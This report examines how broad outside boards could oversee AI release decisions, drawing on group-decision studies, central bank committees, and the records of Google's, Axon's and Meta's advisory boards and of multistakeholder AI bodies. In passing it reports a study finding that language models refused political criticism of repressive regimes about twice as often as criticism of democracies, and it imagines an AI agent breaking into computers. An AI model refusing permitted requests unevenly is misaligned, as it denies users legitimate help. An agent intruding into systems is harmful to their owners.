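Stasser and Titus's explanation is partly statistical. If each person in a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), but a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. On a board of nine, the chance rises to 96% for a fact everyone knows but stays at 30% for a fact only one member knows. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer.

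Neglecting unshared information is a serious problem for a representative board, since one reason to appoint people from different groups is that they know different things. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts all their members had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

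Before the meeting, a chair could ask each member to write down any relevant facts that the others might not have. The choice of question may also matter. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, a study in which students discussed a murder mystery, suggests that groups may overlook less information when they believe the question has a demonstrably correct answer. "Can this model help make a weapon?" is closer to having such an answer than "Should we release it?"

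Members should also record their own estimates before the discussion. Talking gives everyone more information but makes their judgements more alike, and without these records the board cannot tell how much its members originally disagreed.

### Groups of students as central bankers

Groups still tend to do better than individuals when everyone sees the same evidence and wants the same result. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and his colleague John Morgan tested this because Blinder suspected committees were slow.

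In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, Blinder and Morgan (2000) first had 100 students, mostly from Princeton, watch a computer draw balls from an urn. The urn began half red and half blue, then changed at an unannounced moment to 70% of one colour. Students had to guess which colour, and lost points for waiting. They were right 84.3% of the time alone and 89.3% in groups of five. The difference shrank to 2.9 percentage points when the researchers left out the early rounds, when students were still learning the game.

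If five people with that individual record had judged independently, their majority would have been right about 97% of the time. The groups achieved less than half of the possible gain, perhaps because all five members were watching the same balls.

The groups needed about as many draws after the change as individuals did (6.6 compared with 6.4). Accuracy was almost the same whether three members had to agree or all five. That is mildly encouraging for unanimity rules, but these students shared the same winnings, whereas the industry and consumer members of a standards board would often want different outcomes.

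In *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008), 252 Berkeley students set interest rates in a simulated economy for 20 quarters. They had to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2% after an unannounced change in demand, and lost a point for every tenth of a percentage point by which they missed either target. Individuals scored 81.1 out of 100 on average and groups scored 86.6. The gap was smaller in an earlier version at Princeton with groups of five, where individuals averaged 85.3 and groups 88.3.

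Doubling group size helped much less. Groups of eight scored 2.3 points more than groups of four, or 1.3 points more after the researchers adjusted for members' individual ability, and neither difference was clearly distinguishable from chance. The larger groups waited for about as much data before reacting and were no more likely to move interest rates in the right direction. They just changed rates slightly less often, which spared them a small penalty.

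Blinder and Morgan measured speed by how much new data people wanted before acting, but they were quite certain that groups in the urn experiment also took more time. The extra time hardly matters to a committee that meets every few weeks, but it would matter to a company deciding whether to shut down an AI agent that is breaking into someone's computers.

About half of the Berkeley groups had a designated leader, the student with the best individual score, who announced decisions, broke ties and earned double. These groups did no better than the others, but not significantly worse. So naming a decision owner doesn't necessarily make a group less accurate, at least when that person cannot overrule everyone else. A dominant leader may be more of a problem. *Committees Versus Individuals*, a London replication of the Princeton work, cites research on US foreign policy in which close-knit groups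 under a strong leader sometimes made decisions that most members disagreed with, especially when short of time.

### Real central banks

Evidence from central banks also favours committees of moderate size. *Too Many Cooks?* (Berger and Nitsch, 2010) compared 33 central banks between 1960 and 2006 and found that inflation was lowest with about five to nine decision-makers. In one estimate, moving from one decision-maker to five was associated with inflation about two percentage points lower, when average inflation was 8%. The benefit disappeared as membership approached ten.

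Erhart, Lehment and Vasquez Paz (2010), in *Monetary policy committee size and inflation volatility*, studied 75 countries between 2000 and 2005 and found that inflation was more volatile where committees had fewer than five members. They found no further advantage in larger committees, and no evidence of harm. Many central banks have committees near the top of Berger and Nitsch's range. Committees at banks that target inflation averaged 9.5 members in 2024, according to Central Banking's *MPCs largest in inflation-targeting central banks*.

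These are correlations, and countries do not choose their committees at random. Only eight of the 75 countries had committees smaller than five, as Berger and Nitsch note of an earlier version of the study. Low inflation is also an incomplete measure of good policy, since a central bank can achieve it by causing needless unemployment. Still, like the experiments, the results suggest that one person is too few and that adding more people soon stops helping.

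Berger and Nitsch also found that inflation tended to be lower where the law required regional representatives on the committees, perhaps because they brought information that others lacked. Seats for government or industry had no significant effect. This gives some support to choosing members for what they learn from where they work, though the finding may partly reflect other differences between countries.

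Even well-informed members may learn the wrong lesson from experience. Laarits et al. (2025) examined over forty years of meetings of the US rate-setting committee and found that members had distinct and persistent ideas of how the economy works. The committee gave more weight to members whose ideas fitted recent data, which can improve decisions but can also make a group overreact to the latest figures. After several harmless releases, an AI board might listen more to its optimists, even though those releases would be weak evidence about a much more capable model.

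Outsiders rarely see disagreements of this kind, though it is useful to know about them. UT Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes sharp differences of opinion behind the Federal Reserve's unified announcements. An AI board that published only its decisions would also hide how uncertain its members had been.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Inflation figures eventually show whether a central bank met its target. Evidence could similarly settle some, but not all, of the questions involved in a decision to release an AI system.

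Whether a model can help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon is a question of fact. It may be very hard to answer, but the answer does not depend on what the board thinks. How much of that risk to accept, in return for what benefits and for whom, is a question of value.

The jury theorem applies only if there is a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have such answers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theorem could apply if they do. But there is no agreed way to check whether a board member is right about acceptable risk 60% of the time or 40%. Without knowing this, a board's founders cannot use the theorem to work out whether adding members would make its value judgements better or worse.

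Whether a model is safe enough to release depends on both how dangerous it is and how much danger is acceptable. Suppose one board member thinks the chance of a serious attack is 1% and finds that intolerable, while another thinks it is 5% and finds that acceptable. The first votes no and the second votes yes, and a simple tally would not show that the second believes the model is more dangerous. The board would do better to collect estimates of the danger first and then debate how much to accept.

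### What kind of breadth helps with each

For questions of fact, a board needs competent people with different methods and separate sources of evidence. On biological weapons, these might include a microbiologist with laboratory experience, a team that specialises in defeating safeguards, an investigator of real misuse, and testers who do not depend on the developer's results. Five to nine members are probably enough, since a larger panel would be little more accurate and might leave each member less responsible for the decision. Medicines regulators already ask panels of outside experts to take non-binding votes on factual questions.

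People affected by a release also know relevant facts. An engineer at a small water company may know that it would take months to repair a flaw that an AI agent could exploit in an afternoon. The engineer can tell the panel this without having a vote.

Questions of value need a different kind of breadth. The virologist who estimates the danger has no special authority to decide how much of it a nurse or a hospital patient should accept. The people who would bear the risk should have a say, and so should those who would lose something if the company held the model back.

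If seven members of a nine-person board speak for groups that would benefit from a release and two speak for groups that would be exposed to attacks, the board could approve the release by seven votes to two without anyone making a factual mistake. Whether that is fair depends on what the majority owes the people at risk. Adding seats in the same proportions would not change the result.

A visibly varied membership can make a body's decisions easier to accept. *Diverse Policy Committees Can Reach Underrepresented Groups* reports a randomised trial that drew people's attention to women and minority members of the US rate-setting committee. Women and Black respondents then trusted the Federal Reserve more, and white men did not react negatively. This trust is a benefit, but a board could win it while making poor decisions.

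The board cannot fully separate factual questions from value questions, because someone has to decide how much evidence of danger is enough. Suppose experts put the chance that a model could substantially help a weapon-maker at 30%. If people consider releasing a dangerous model nine times as bad as needlessly delaying a harmless one, the company should hold back any model whose chance exceeds 10%, or 1/(1 + 9), including this one. If they consider the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the company should release it. Experts who answer only "yes" or "no" choose the threshold for everyone else, so the board should ask them for the probability.

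## What happened when companies set up broad outside boards?

Google, Axon and Meta have each invited a varied group of outsiders to advise them or, in Meta's case, to overrule them. Google closed its council in 2019, nine days after announcing it, because of a dispute over its members. Most of Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022, when the company announced a more ambitious version of a product they had advised against. Meta's Oversight Board is still working after six years, but Meta largely controls what the board may review and how long it is funded.

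| | Google's council | Axon's AI ethics board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | 11 in 2019, apparently 12 in 2022 | 20 in July 2026 |
| Who chose the first members | Google | Axon's directors | Meta, with co-chairs it had picked |
| Powers | Advice | Advice | Binding decisions on posts, advice on policy |
| Money | No fund of its own | Fees from Axon | A trust that Meta funds |
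| Outcome | Closed in April 2019 | Nine members resigned in June 2022 | Has funding through 2028 |

### The dispute over Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023). Most were academics. The others included a former US diplomat; Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

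James had opposed new legal protections for transgender people, and more than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her. Some also objected to Gibbens because staff had protested against Google's work on military drones the year before. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned from the council within days. Dropping James would have confirmed the complaints of Republicans who already accused Google of bias against conservatives, but keeping her risked losing more members and angering staff further. Google closed the council on 4 April.

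Google and the petitioners disagreed about what a seat on the board meant. Google could defend James as resembling the many Americans who shared her views, which Pitkin calls descriptive representation. The petitioners saw her seat as a sign that Google accepted those views, which is closer to symbolic representation. No conservative organisation had nominated her and no group had chosen any of the other seven members, so neither side could settle the argument by pointing to a mandate.

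Schuett and colleagues attribute the failure partly to these appointments, and suggest that companies have a special committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members. That would probably help, but the council also had no power over any particular decision, so outsiders had little to judge it by except its members.

Meta faced a similar complaint in May 2020, when Republican politicians said that the first members of its Oversight Board leaned left. By then Meta had put $130 million into a trust for the board and given up the power to dismiss members, and the board kept operating. Broad membership gave critics of both companies grounds for dispute, but only Google could end the dispute by closing its council.

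### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. Its ethics board brought together specialists in AI, policing and civil liberties, and formally met twice a year. Schuett and colleagues report that each member received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, or $15,000 for a full year. The board could only advise, but for a time Axon followed its advice. In 2019 the board recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed not to sell the technology for the time being.

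In the spring of 2022 the members voted eight to four against a small trial of a Taser-armed drone, which police would have used only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. Knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, they also worked out what controls the trial would need and began writing a public report.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board had never voted on this much more ambitious plan, and before the announcement members had pleaded with the company to pull back.

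Nine members of Axon's outside board resigned within days, and Axon paused the project. Schuett and colleagues say the board had eleven members, a figure apparently taken from its 2019 report. But twelve people voted in 2022, so nine out of twelve is more likely. Later that year Axon announced a larger replacement, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain. The council has a narrower job than the old board, giving feedback on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens".

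Axon's old board had members with relevant and varied experience, and there was no fight over who sat on it. The members reached a clear answer, though a third of them disagreed with it. The problem was that Axon did not have to follow that answer, or consult the board before announcing a bigger project. The resignations may have persuaded Smith to pause, although he was also facing heavy public criticism.

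Members can use resignation as a sanction only once, and they then lose whatever influence they had. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, the technology that the old board had advised against.

The board did at least make it easier to see who was responsible. Smith had announced the plan himself, and the board had already voted on record against a milder version, so he could hardly claim he hadn't been warned. But the public learned of the vote only because the departing members disclosed it. A company that wants credit for consulting outsiders could promise to publish their vote before it acts.

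### How a case reaches Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, announced its board in 2018 after scandals over hate speech and users' private data. Members chose their first cases in October 2020. They review Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) records a general view among the people it consulted about the Oversight Board's design that representing everyone would be "practically impossible", and that each member should serve all users instead of one constituency. The board's size supports this view. It had 20 members in July (Oversight Board, 2026), and Meta has more than three billion users, so each member would have had to represent over 150 million people.

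The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) require members from seven regions of the world. These members bring knowledge of their regions but do not act as delegates for them.

According to Lawfare, a user whose post Facebook removes must first use up the company's internal appeals and then has 15 days to ask the board for a review. Someone who reported a post that Facebook left up can do the same, and Meta can also refer cases. A committee of board members picks the cases by majority vote, although a majority of the whole board can override its choices. The committee looks for cases that could guide many later decisions.

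A small panel then decides each case. In an early outline of the process, the Oversight Board allowed two weeks for public comments before assigning five members. The board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023) requires at least one of them to come from the region concerned. The panel tries to reach consensus. If it can't, it decides by majority and may publish the dissenters' reasons. Every board member receives the draft decision, and a majority of the whole board can send the case to a new panel.

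Assigning cases to panels is a sensible way to get some of the benefit of a broad board without convening all of it every time. A member who knows how people in Iran use a slogan can sit on the panel for a case about it, and the other 15 members can still catch a bad decision. The drawback is that panels may stay anonymous, to protect members' safety and independent judgement. A user who thinks a three-to-two decision was wrong can blame the board but may never learn which three members made it.

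A more common complaint is that the board is slow. It aims to decide standard cases within 90 days. Since 2023, Meta has been able to request an expedited review, which the co-chairs can refuse. An expedited review takes between 48 hours and 30 days, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster*. Meta defends the slower process by saying that it designed the board to deliberate with input from experts, while the company makes the first decision on millions of posts.

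That defence is reasonable when a ruling will guide later cases, but it doesn't help the protester, whose demonstration may be over long before the ruling. An AI standards body would face a similar problem, since a three-month review after a release could end after the model had done most of its harm. Reviewing the model beforehand would avoid this but could delay every release, including the harmless ones.

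### What is binding and what is advisory

A decision to remove or restore a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. If the same content appears elsewhere in a similar context, Meta only has to consider whether applying the decision there is technically and operationally feasible. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, either in a case or in a "policy advisory opinion" that Meta has requested. Meta must respond publicly to recommendations, normally within 60 days, but it can refuse them.

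Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reports that in a September 2026 case the board made Facebook take down deepfakes showing a Muslim campaigner and a local councillor in Scotland, and issued nine recommendations. The order protected those two people, but protection for anyone else shown in a deepfake depends mainly on whether Meta accepts the recommendations.

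The Oversight Board's binding decisions cover very little of what Meta does. The board receives millions of requests but has published just over 200 decisions, and Meta does not have to follow the broader advice that could help everyone else. A similar board for AI could overrule a chatbot's answer to one user, but the company would still decide whether to release the chatbot.

The Oversight Board's decisions are "binding" only in a qualified sense. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, says that the board exists at the whim of its creator and that its decisions technically bind no one. Schuett and colleagues are more optimistic about outside boards because a contract can oblige the company to comply, but they note that the worst legal consequence of refusing is liability for breach of contract. No court or regulator backs the board as it would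 a licensing agency. Still, Meta has kept its promise on individual posts, according to the board, and openly breaking it would embarrass the company.

### Does the board let Meta pass on responsibility?

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted the board because he thought Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech on its own. The board could also give the company an excuse for unpopular decisions. Meta denies this in an FAQ, saying that it makes the first decision in every case and stands by it.

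The Oversight Board's best-known case was Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, which the company asked the board to review. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected to its indefinite length, because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty. It accused the company of trying to avoid its responsibilities by imposing a vague penalty and leaving the board to resolve it. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and in June the company set the suspension at two years.

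The board's members could send the decision back to Facebook, rather than simply take the blame for it, because they had to publish reasons and because Facebook had written rules to compare the penalty with. A board that could only approve or reject a release would have found it harder to tell a company that it had not done its own job.

### Who pays the members and who can remove them

Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, which funds a separate company that employs the board's staff and contracts with its members. If Meta dislikes a decision, it cannot take back money already in the trust. Members' pay, reportedly a six-figure sum for part-time work, does not depend on what they decide, so they gain nothing directly by siding with Meta.

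Members of the Oversight Board serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. They can be removed only for breaking the code of conduct, and the charter expressly rules out removing anyone over a decision about content. Two-thirds of the board, not counting the member concerned, must vote for a removal, and then the managers of the separate company must approve it and the trustees must consent. The managers can take away a co-chair's leadership role without a board vote, but they cannot take away the co-chair's seat that way.

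Meta has some indirect influence because it appoints the trustees, but it cannot dismiss a board member itself. Since the first round, the board has also chosen its own new members, subject to formal appointment. Members can annoy the company at little personal risk compared with Axon's advisers.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board are hard to hold to account. In Bovens's terms, they are answerable, since they publish reasons that anyone can criticise, but users cannot vote them out, and neither trustees nor colleagues can remove them for judging badly. Democracies accept something like this from judges because a legislature can change the law that judges apply. In the board's case, Meta writes the rules, and although it can't punish a member for a decision, it can let the whole board run out of money.

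### The board's record

In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (2025), the Oversight Board counts more than 300 recommendations and reports that Meta has implemented 75% of them. Board members Yoshino and Lemos give roughly the same figure for those that Meta adopted "either whole or in part", which is a weaker claim because it could count partly implemented recommendations as successes. The board's data team asks Meta for proof of implementation and does its own assessment, which is better than taking the company's word. But the board has an interest in a high number and gets much of its evidence from Meta.

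Meta counts the recommendations it has responded to, and a response can be a refusal. By the end of 2025 it had responded to 326, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). If the board's 75% applies to all 326, Meta has adopted no part of around 80 of them.

The percentage of recommendations that Meta accepts also gives every recommendation equal weight. Members who know what Meta is likely to accept could raise the percentage by asking for less, and the board describes its work with the company as continuous negotiation. Individual cases are more informative than this percentage.

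One of the clearest successes involved "marg bar Khamenei", a slogan from the 2022 protests in Iran that can be translated as "death to Khamenei". Meta had treated it as a threat to kill Iran's leader, but the board decided that protesters were using it to mean "down with Khamenei". After Meta changed its approach, Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. The protests might explain some of the rise, but Meta had clearly been removing political speech because of a literal translation.

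The board also made 32 recommendations about "cross-check", a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. This extra review had left some harmful posts up for weeks or months. A whistleblower, not the board, had revealed that the programme existed, but the board then got details from Meta that the public had never seen. In the first half of 2023, Meta reported that it was resolving 90% of new tasks in its review queues 96% faster than six months earlier.

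Meta has been less willing to share evidence about its mistakes. After it wrongly removed posts from both sides of the abortion debate, the board asked it to regularly publish the data it uses to measure how accurately it enforces one policy. According to the five-year report, Meta had not provided the data. Without it, outsiders could not tell whether the wrongful removals were isolated errors.

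The members' diversity probably contributed to the Iranian decision, since people who know a language's politics are less likely to misread a slogan. It is hard to say how much, because panels can also consult experts and read public comments. Having a broad membership does not seem to have stopped the board from reaching decisions. Some critics, including academics the Sun Journal mentions, find the board slow, and circulating drafts to members around the world may be part of the reason. But most of what the board has failed to change was outside its binding powers.

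The largest example came in January 2025, when Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hate speech. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* (2026) reports that he did not consult the board, even though Meta had sometimes asked its advice on major policy changes. Board members criticised the new rules in April. Later that year Meta asked them how to extend Community Notes, its replacement for fact-checking, to other countries, after it had already chosen the system for the United States.

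Axon had done much the same with its drone. Both companies consulted outsiders when it suited them, but not on the decision that mattered most. A board with excellent members and a published procedure can still have little influence if the company chooses which questions to ask it.

### Meta's money after 2028

When the board criticised Meta's new rules in April 2025, its co-chair Paolo Carozza saw no reason to think the company had become dissatisfied with it, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). A year later, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* (2026) cited sources who said Meta might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's budget significantly and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and it was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. Staff expected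 more layoffs.

Meta was looking for savings to pay for AI infrastructure and had been moving moderation work from people to automated systems. The reports contain no evidence that Meta cut the funding to punish the board for its criticism. But even without a threat, board members know that Meta will decide on the next payment.

On 28 May 2026, Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta had added enough money to secure the board's operations through 2028, but did not give the amount. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that in 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. The board has received more than $280 million in total.

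That comes to about $1.4 million per published decision, although the money also paid for recommendations, research and sorting appeals. This is expensive for correcting individual mistakes, but it may be quite cheap if the recommendations improve rules that apply to billions of people.

An irrevocable trust protects only the money already in it. A permanent endowment would give the board more independence. If the board spent $30 million a year and could safely draw 4% of its capital, it would need about $750 million, more than two and a half times what Meta has paid so far. Meta could afford that, but it would then have no financial hold over the board. Because the board chooses its own members and can't remove them for poor judgement, someone else would need the power to hold it to account.

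### Why the board cannot simply work for AI companies

The board could also reduce its dependence on Meta by finding more clients. A source told Engadget that some AI companies have privately said they would be open to working with it, and formal talks with Meta about the idea began in the autumn of 2025. In October 2026, members wrote an open letter to AI developers, the Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). They have also recommended a similar structure for the industry.

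The board cannot work for other companies unless its charter is changed, which requires a majority of the trustees, a majority of the board and Meta's agreement. By late May 2026 Meta had not moved forward with the necessary changes, according to Tolomia. Meta's worry is understandable, because board members have received confidential briefings on how its systems work, and some of the possible clients now compete with it in AI. A confidentiality agreement might deal with the briefings, but Meta would still have an interest in keeping its rivals from getting the board's help.

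Meta can therefore both cut the board's income and prevent it from earning money elsewhere. A board set up by several companies would avoid some of this problem if its founding documents let it accept new members without any one company's consent. If each of five companies paid a fifth of the budget, one could leave without forcing the board to close, though all five might still agree to cut its funding.

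For now, members of Meta's Oversight Board can study AI companies without the companies' permission. In July 2026 the board published research on language models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. According to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026), the models refused requests for political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as requests for criticism of more democratic ones. The board called for more transparency. Meta has agreed to answer the board's recommendations within 60 days, but the other four companies have never agreed to answer them at all.

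## How much influence do participants have in multistakeholder AI institutions?

Multistakeholder AI institutions bring together companies, governments, civil society and researchers. Participants can usually speak and sometimes affect what gets discussed, but they almost never vote on anything that binds an AI company. The main institutions have no authority over whether a company releases a model, so their record is better evidence about consultation than about how a broad body would handle a deployment decision.

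A participant with a seat can attend meetings. If she also has a voice, she can present evidence or arguments to the people who decide, early enough to affect the outcome. A vote gives her a share of the decision, but its value depends on what is being decided. For example, a director who votes on a charity's strategy has no say over what the charity's corporate donors sell.

The Policy Network on AI (PNAI), part of the UN's Internet Governance Forum, argued in a submission to the UN that inclusion should be measured by whether people can shape outcomes. It described the participation of groups such as informal workers and Indigenous communities as "often consultative rather than influential" (PNAI, 2026).

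| Institution | Who has a seat | Who votes, and on what |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Companies and nonprofits | Its board, on strategy and new partners |
| Global Partnership on AI | Governments and outside experts | Governments, on priorities and membership |
| AI summits | Those the host government admits | Governments, by signing a declaration or refusing to |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The experts settle the content of their own reports |
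| UN Global Dialogue | Governments and other groups | Nobody |

### The Partnership on AI

Technology companies including Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI in September 2016. The nonprofit brings together companies, campaigners and academics to work out good practice.

According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the organization's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits, and the first board had six of each. If each side votes together, neither can outvote the other. But the directors vote on overall strategy and applications from new partners, and do not determine what individual projects conclude. This prevents a Microsoft director from softening a report that threatens the company's profits, but it also prevents a director from a civil rights group from making the report tougher.

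The Partnership on AI received 53% of its revenue from companies and 47% from philanthropy, according to its *Annual report 2025* (2026). The main corporate contributions are not tied to particular projects, so a company can't buy a favourable study. It could still stop contributing, and the Partnership would struggle if several large companies did so at once.

### Why Access Now left

Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year. In its resignation letter, it complained of an "increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that permits mass surveillance, but members disagreed so radically that the Partnership's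 publications were of little use to it.

The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* that changing industry practice takes time and that her organisation had been running programmes for only two years. As evidence of progress, she cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection contest that the Partnership oversaw. She said its work on fairness and transparency had also influenced companies, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chooses case by case where it can have the most impact.

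It was reasonable for a young organisation to ask for patience, but nobody outside could check a claim about unnamed companies. The Partnership had also managed to take a position on other disputed subjects, such as the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial, which it opposed. Facial recognition was more awkward because the Partnership's members included Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known vendors, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported campaigns for bans. More than half of the 100-odd members were nonprofit, civic or human rights groups. A ballot of all members might well have gone against the vendors, but the Partnership's published rules do not provide for one.

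Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales of facial recognition to American police that June, during the largest protests in US history. Outside pressure may have influenced them more than anything their fellow members said in meetings.

Access Now's resignation does not prove that civil society had no influence. An organisation that wants a product banned is likely to be disappointed by a body that seeks agreement with the companies selling it, even if it has a voice there. The complaint about consultation is harder to dismiss, since a company can consult campaigners regularly without accepting any of their demands. Amnesty, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were all members in 2020, but they are not among the partners that the Partnership thanked in its 2025 annual report. The report does not explain their absence, and it still lists the ACLU.

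The Partnership on AI has since moved closer to questions of deployment. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, first published in 2023, is a voluntary framework for companies that release general-purpose models, and the organisation says it also worked on the EU's code of practice in 2025. It now checks what companies disclose after a release. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, its researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports about 13 developers to see whether they share information about how people use their models, support research on the effects, report incidents and publish user feedback.

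A few leading developers were working out what to share and how, while the rest often lagged. The researchers concluded that the public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists all 13 developers, including Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, none of which the annual report names as a partner. The Partnership can therefore assess a company that has never joined. But a developer that ignores the guidance, partner or not, risks little more than an unflattering comparison.

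### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI, unlike the similarly named Partnership on AI, is made up of governments. Canada and France proposed it, and fourteen countries and the European Union launched it in June 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, hosted its secretariat. Experts from universities, companies, trade unions and civil society formed working groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work.

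These experts had more influence than most participants in such bodies, because they wrote the reports and some sat on the steering committee. But a council of ministers held the important votes and decided which countries could join. An expert might persuade a minister that a practice was dangerous, but regulating it at home was still up to the minister's government.

In July 2024 the 44 members of the Global Partnership on AI agreed to merge it with the OECD's work on AI and keep its name. The merger brought the two organisations' experts together and put countries outside the OECD, such as India, on an equal footing with OECD members in the joint programme. The experts did not gain a vote, but governments probably pay more attention to their advice now, since dozens have endorsed the OECD's principles on AI.

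### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also discussed AI at a series of summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, the last in February 2026. Each host decides who may attend and how outsiders can contribute.

*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found that participants' access to the summits had grown more than their influence. Few civil society groups took part in the Bletchley summit. The Paris summit had a steering committee and working groups with members from outside government, but their effect varied, and the organisers restricted access to the main summit. *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* (Sarkar, 2026) adds that critics had faulted the Paris organisers for inviting very few civil society and academic organisations, and even fewer from developing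 countries.

The New Delhi summit was much more open. The Indian government set up working groups, accredited pre-summit events run by other organisations, put civil society sessions on the main programme and admitted the general public. But civil society was not allowed in on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. More than 90 countries signed the final declaration, including the United States and China. It endorsed multistakeholder cooperation but created no way to track whether anyone kept the voluntary commitments made at the summit.

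Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which civil society groups get more and more invitations to speak but remain largely shut out of setting the agenda and making decisions. They attribute this partly to the way the AI summits are organised, with no permanent secretariat and with Switzerland confirmed as the 2027 host only in New Delhi. A large company with permanent lobbying staff can cope with that uncertainty better than a charity that has to raise money for each trip.

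The four writers work for the Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with human rights groups, and for a research centre in Delhi. Their organisations ran a side event at the New Delhi summit as part of a joint project on participation, to which Sarkar also belongs. They know the process well, but they have an interest in wider participation, and their article is an opinion piece. Most of its evidence concerns access, and the exclusion from Modi's speech is a clear example. They also cite a photograph of him holding hands with mostly American chief executives, but this shows only whom the organisers wanted in the picture. They do not trace whether governments used or rejected any particular proposal from a working group.

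They also offer no specific evidence about the Seoul summit, which came closest to deployment decisions. There, in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Studying who drafted that promise, and whose suggestions were kept in the final text, would measure influence better than counting invitations.

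According to the article, wider participation by civil society helped bring issues such as equity and national sovereignty into the summit discussions. But influence over a summit's themes doesn't show that participants can influence a company's next release.

### How the UN chose forty experts

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) puts the number of countries outside existing international AI initiatives at 118. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue, both of which would include these countries. Neither body covers military uses of AI.

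The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out how people join the panel. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 candidates, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. He must consider their expertise, range of disciplines, and balance of regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff are ineligible, and every candidate must disclose conflicts of interest. Governments may nominate candidates, but members serve in a personal capacity.

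Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first panel before the Secretary-General made his selection, the Inquirer reported. In February 2026 the Assembly approved his list of 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US also objected to the selection process, which it called nontransparent. The UN had published its criteria, but criteria alone can't explain why these 40 people were chosen over more than 2,500 others.

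Ukraine objected only to the expert whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said that this expert managed a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose one person without withholding support from the other 39.

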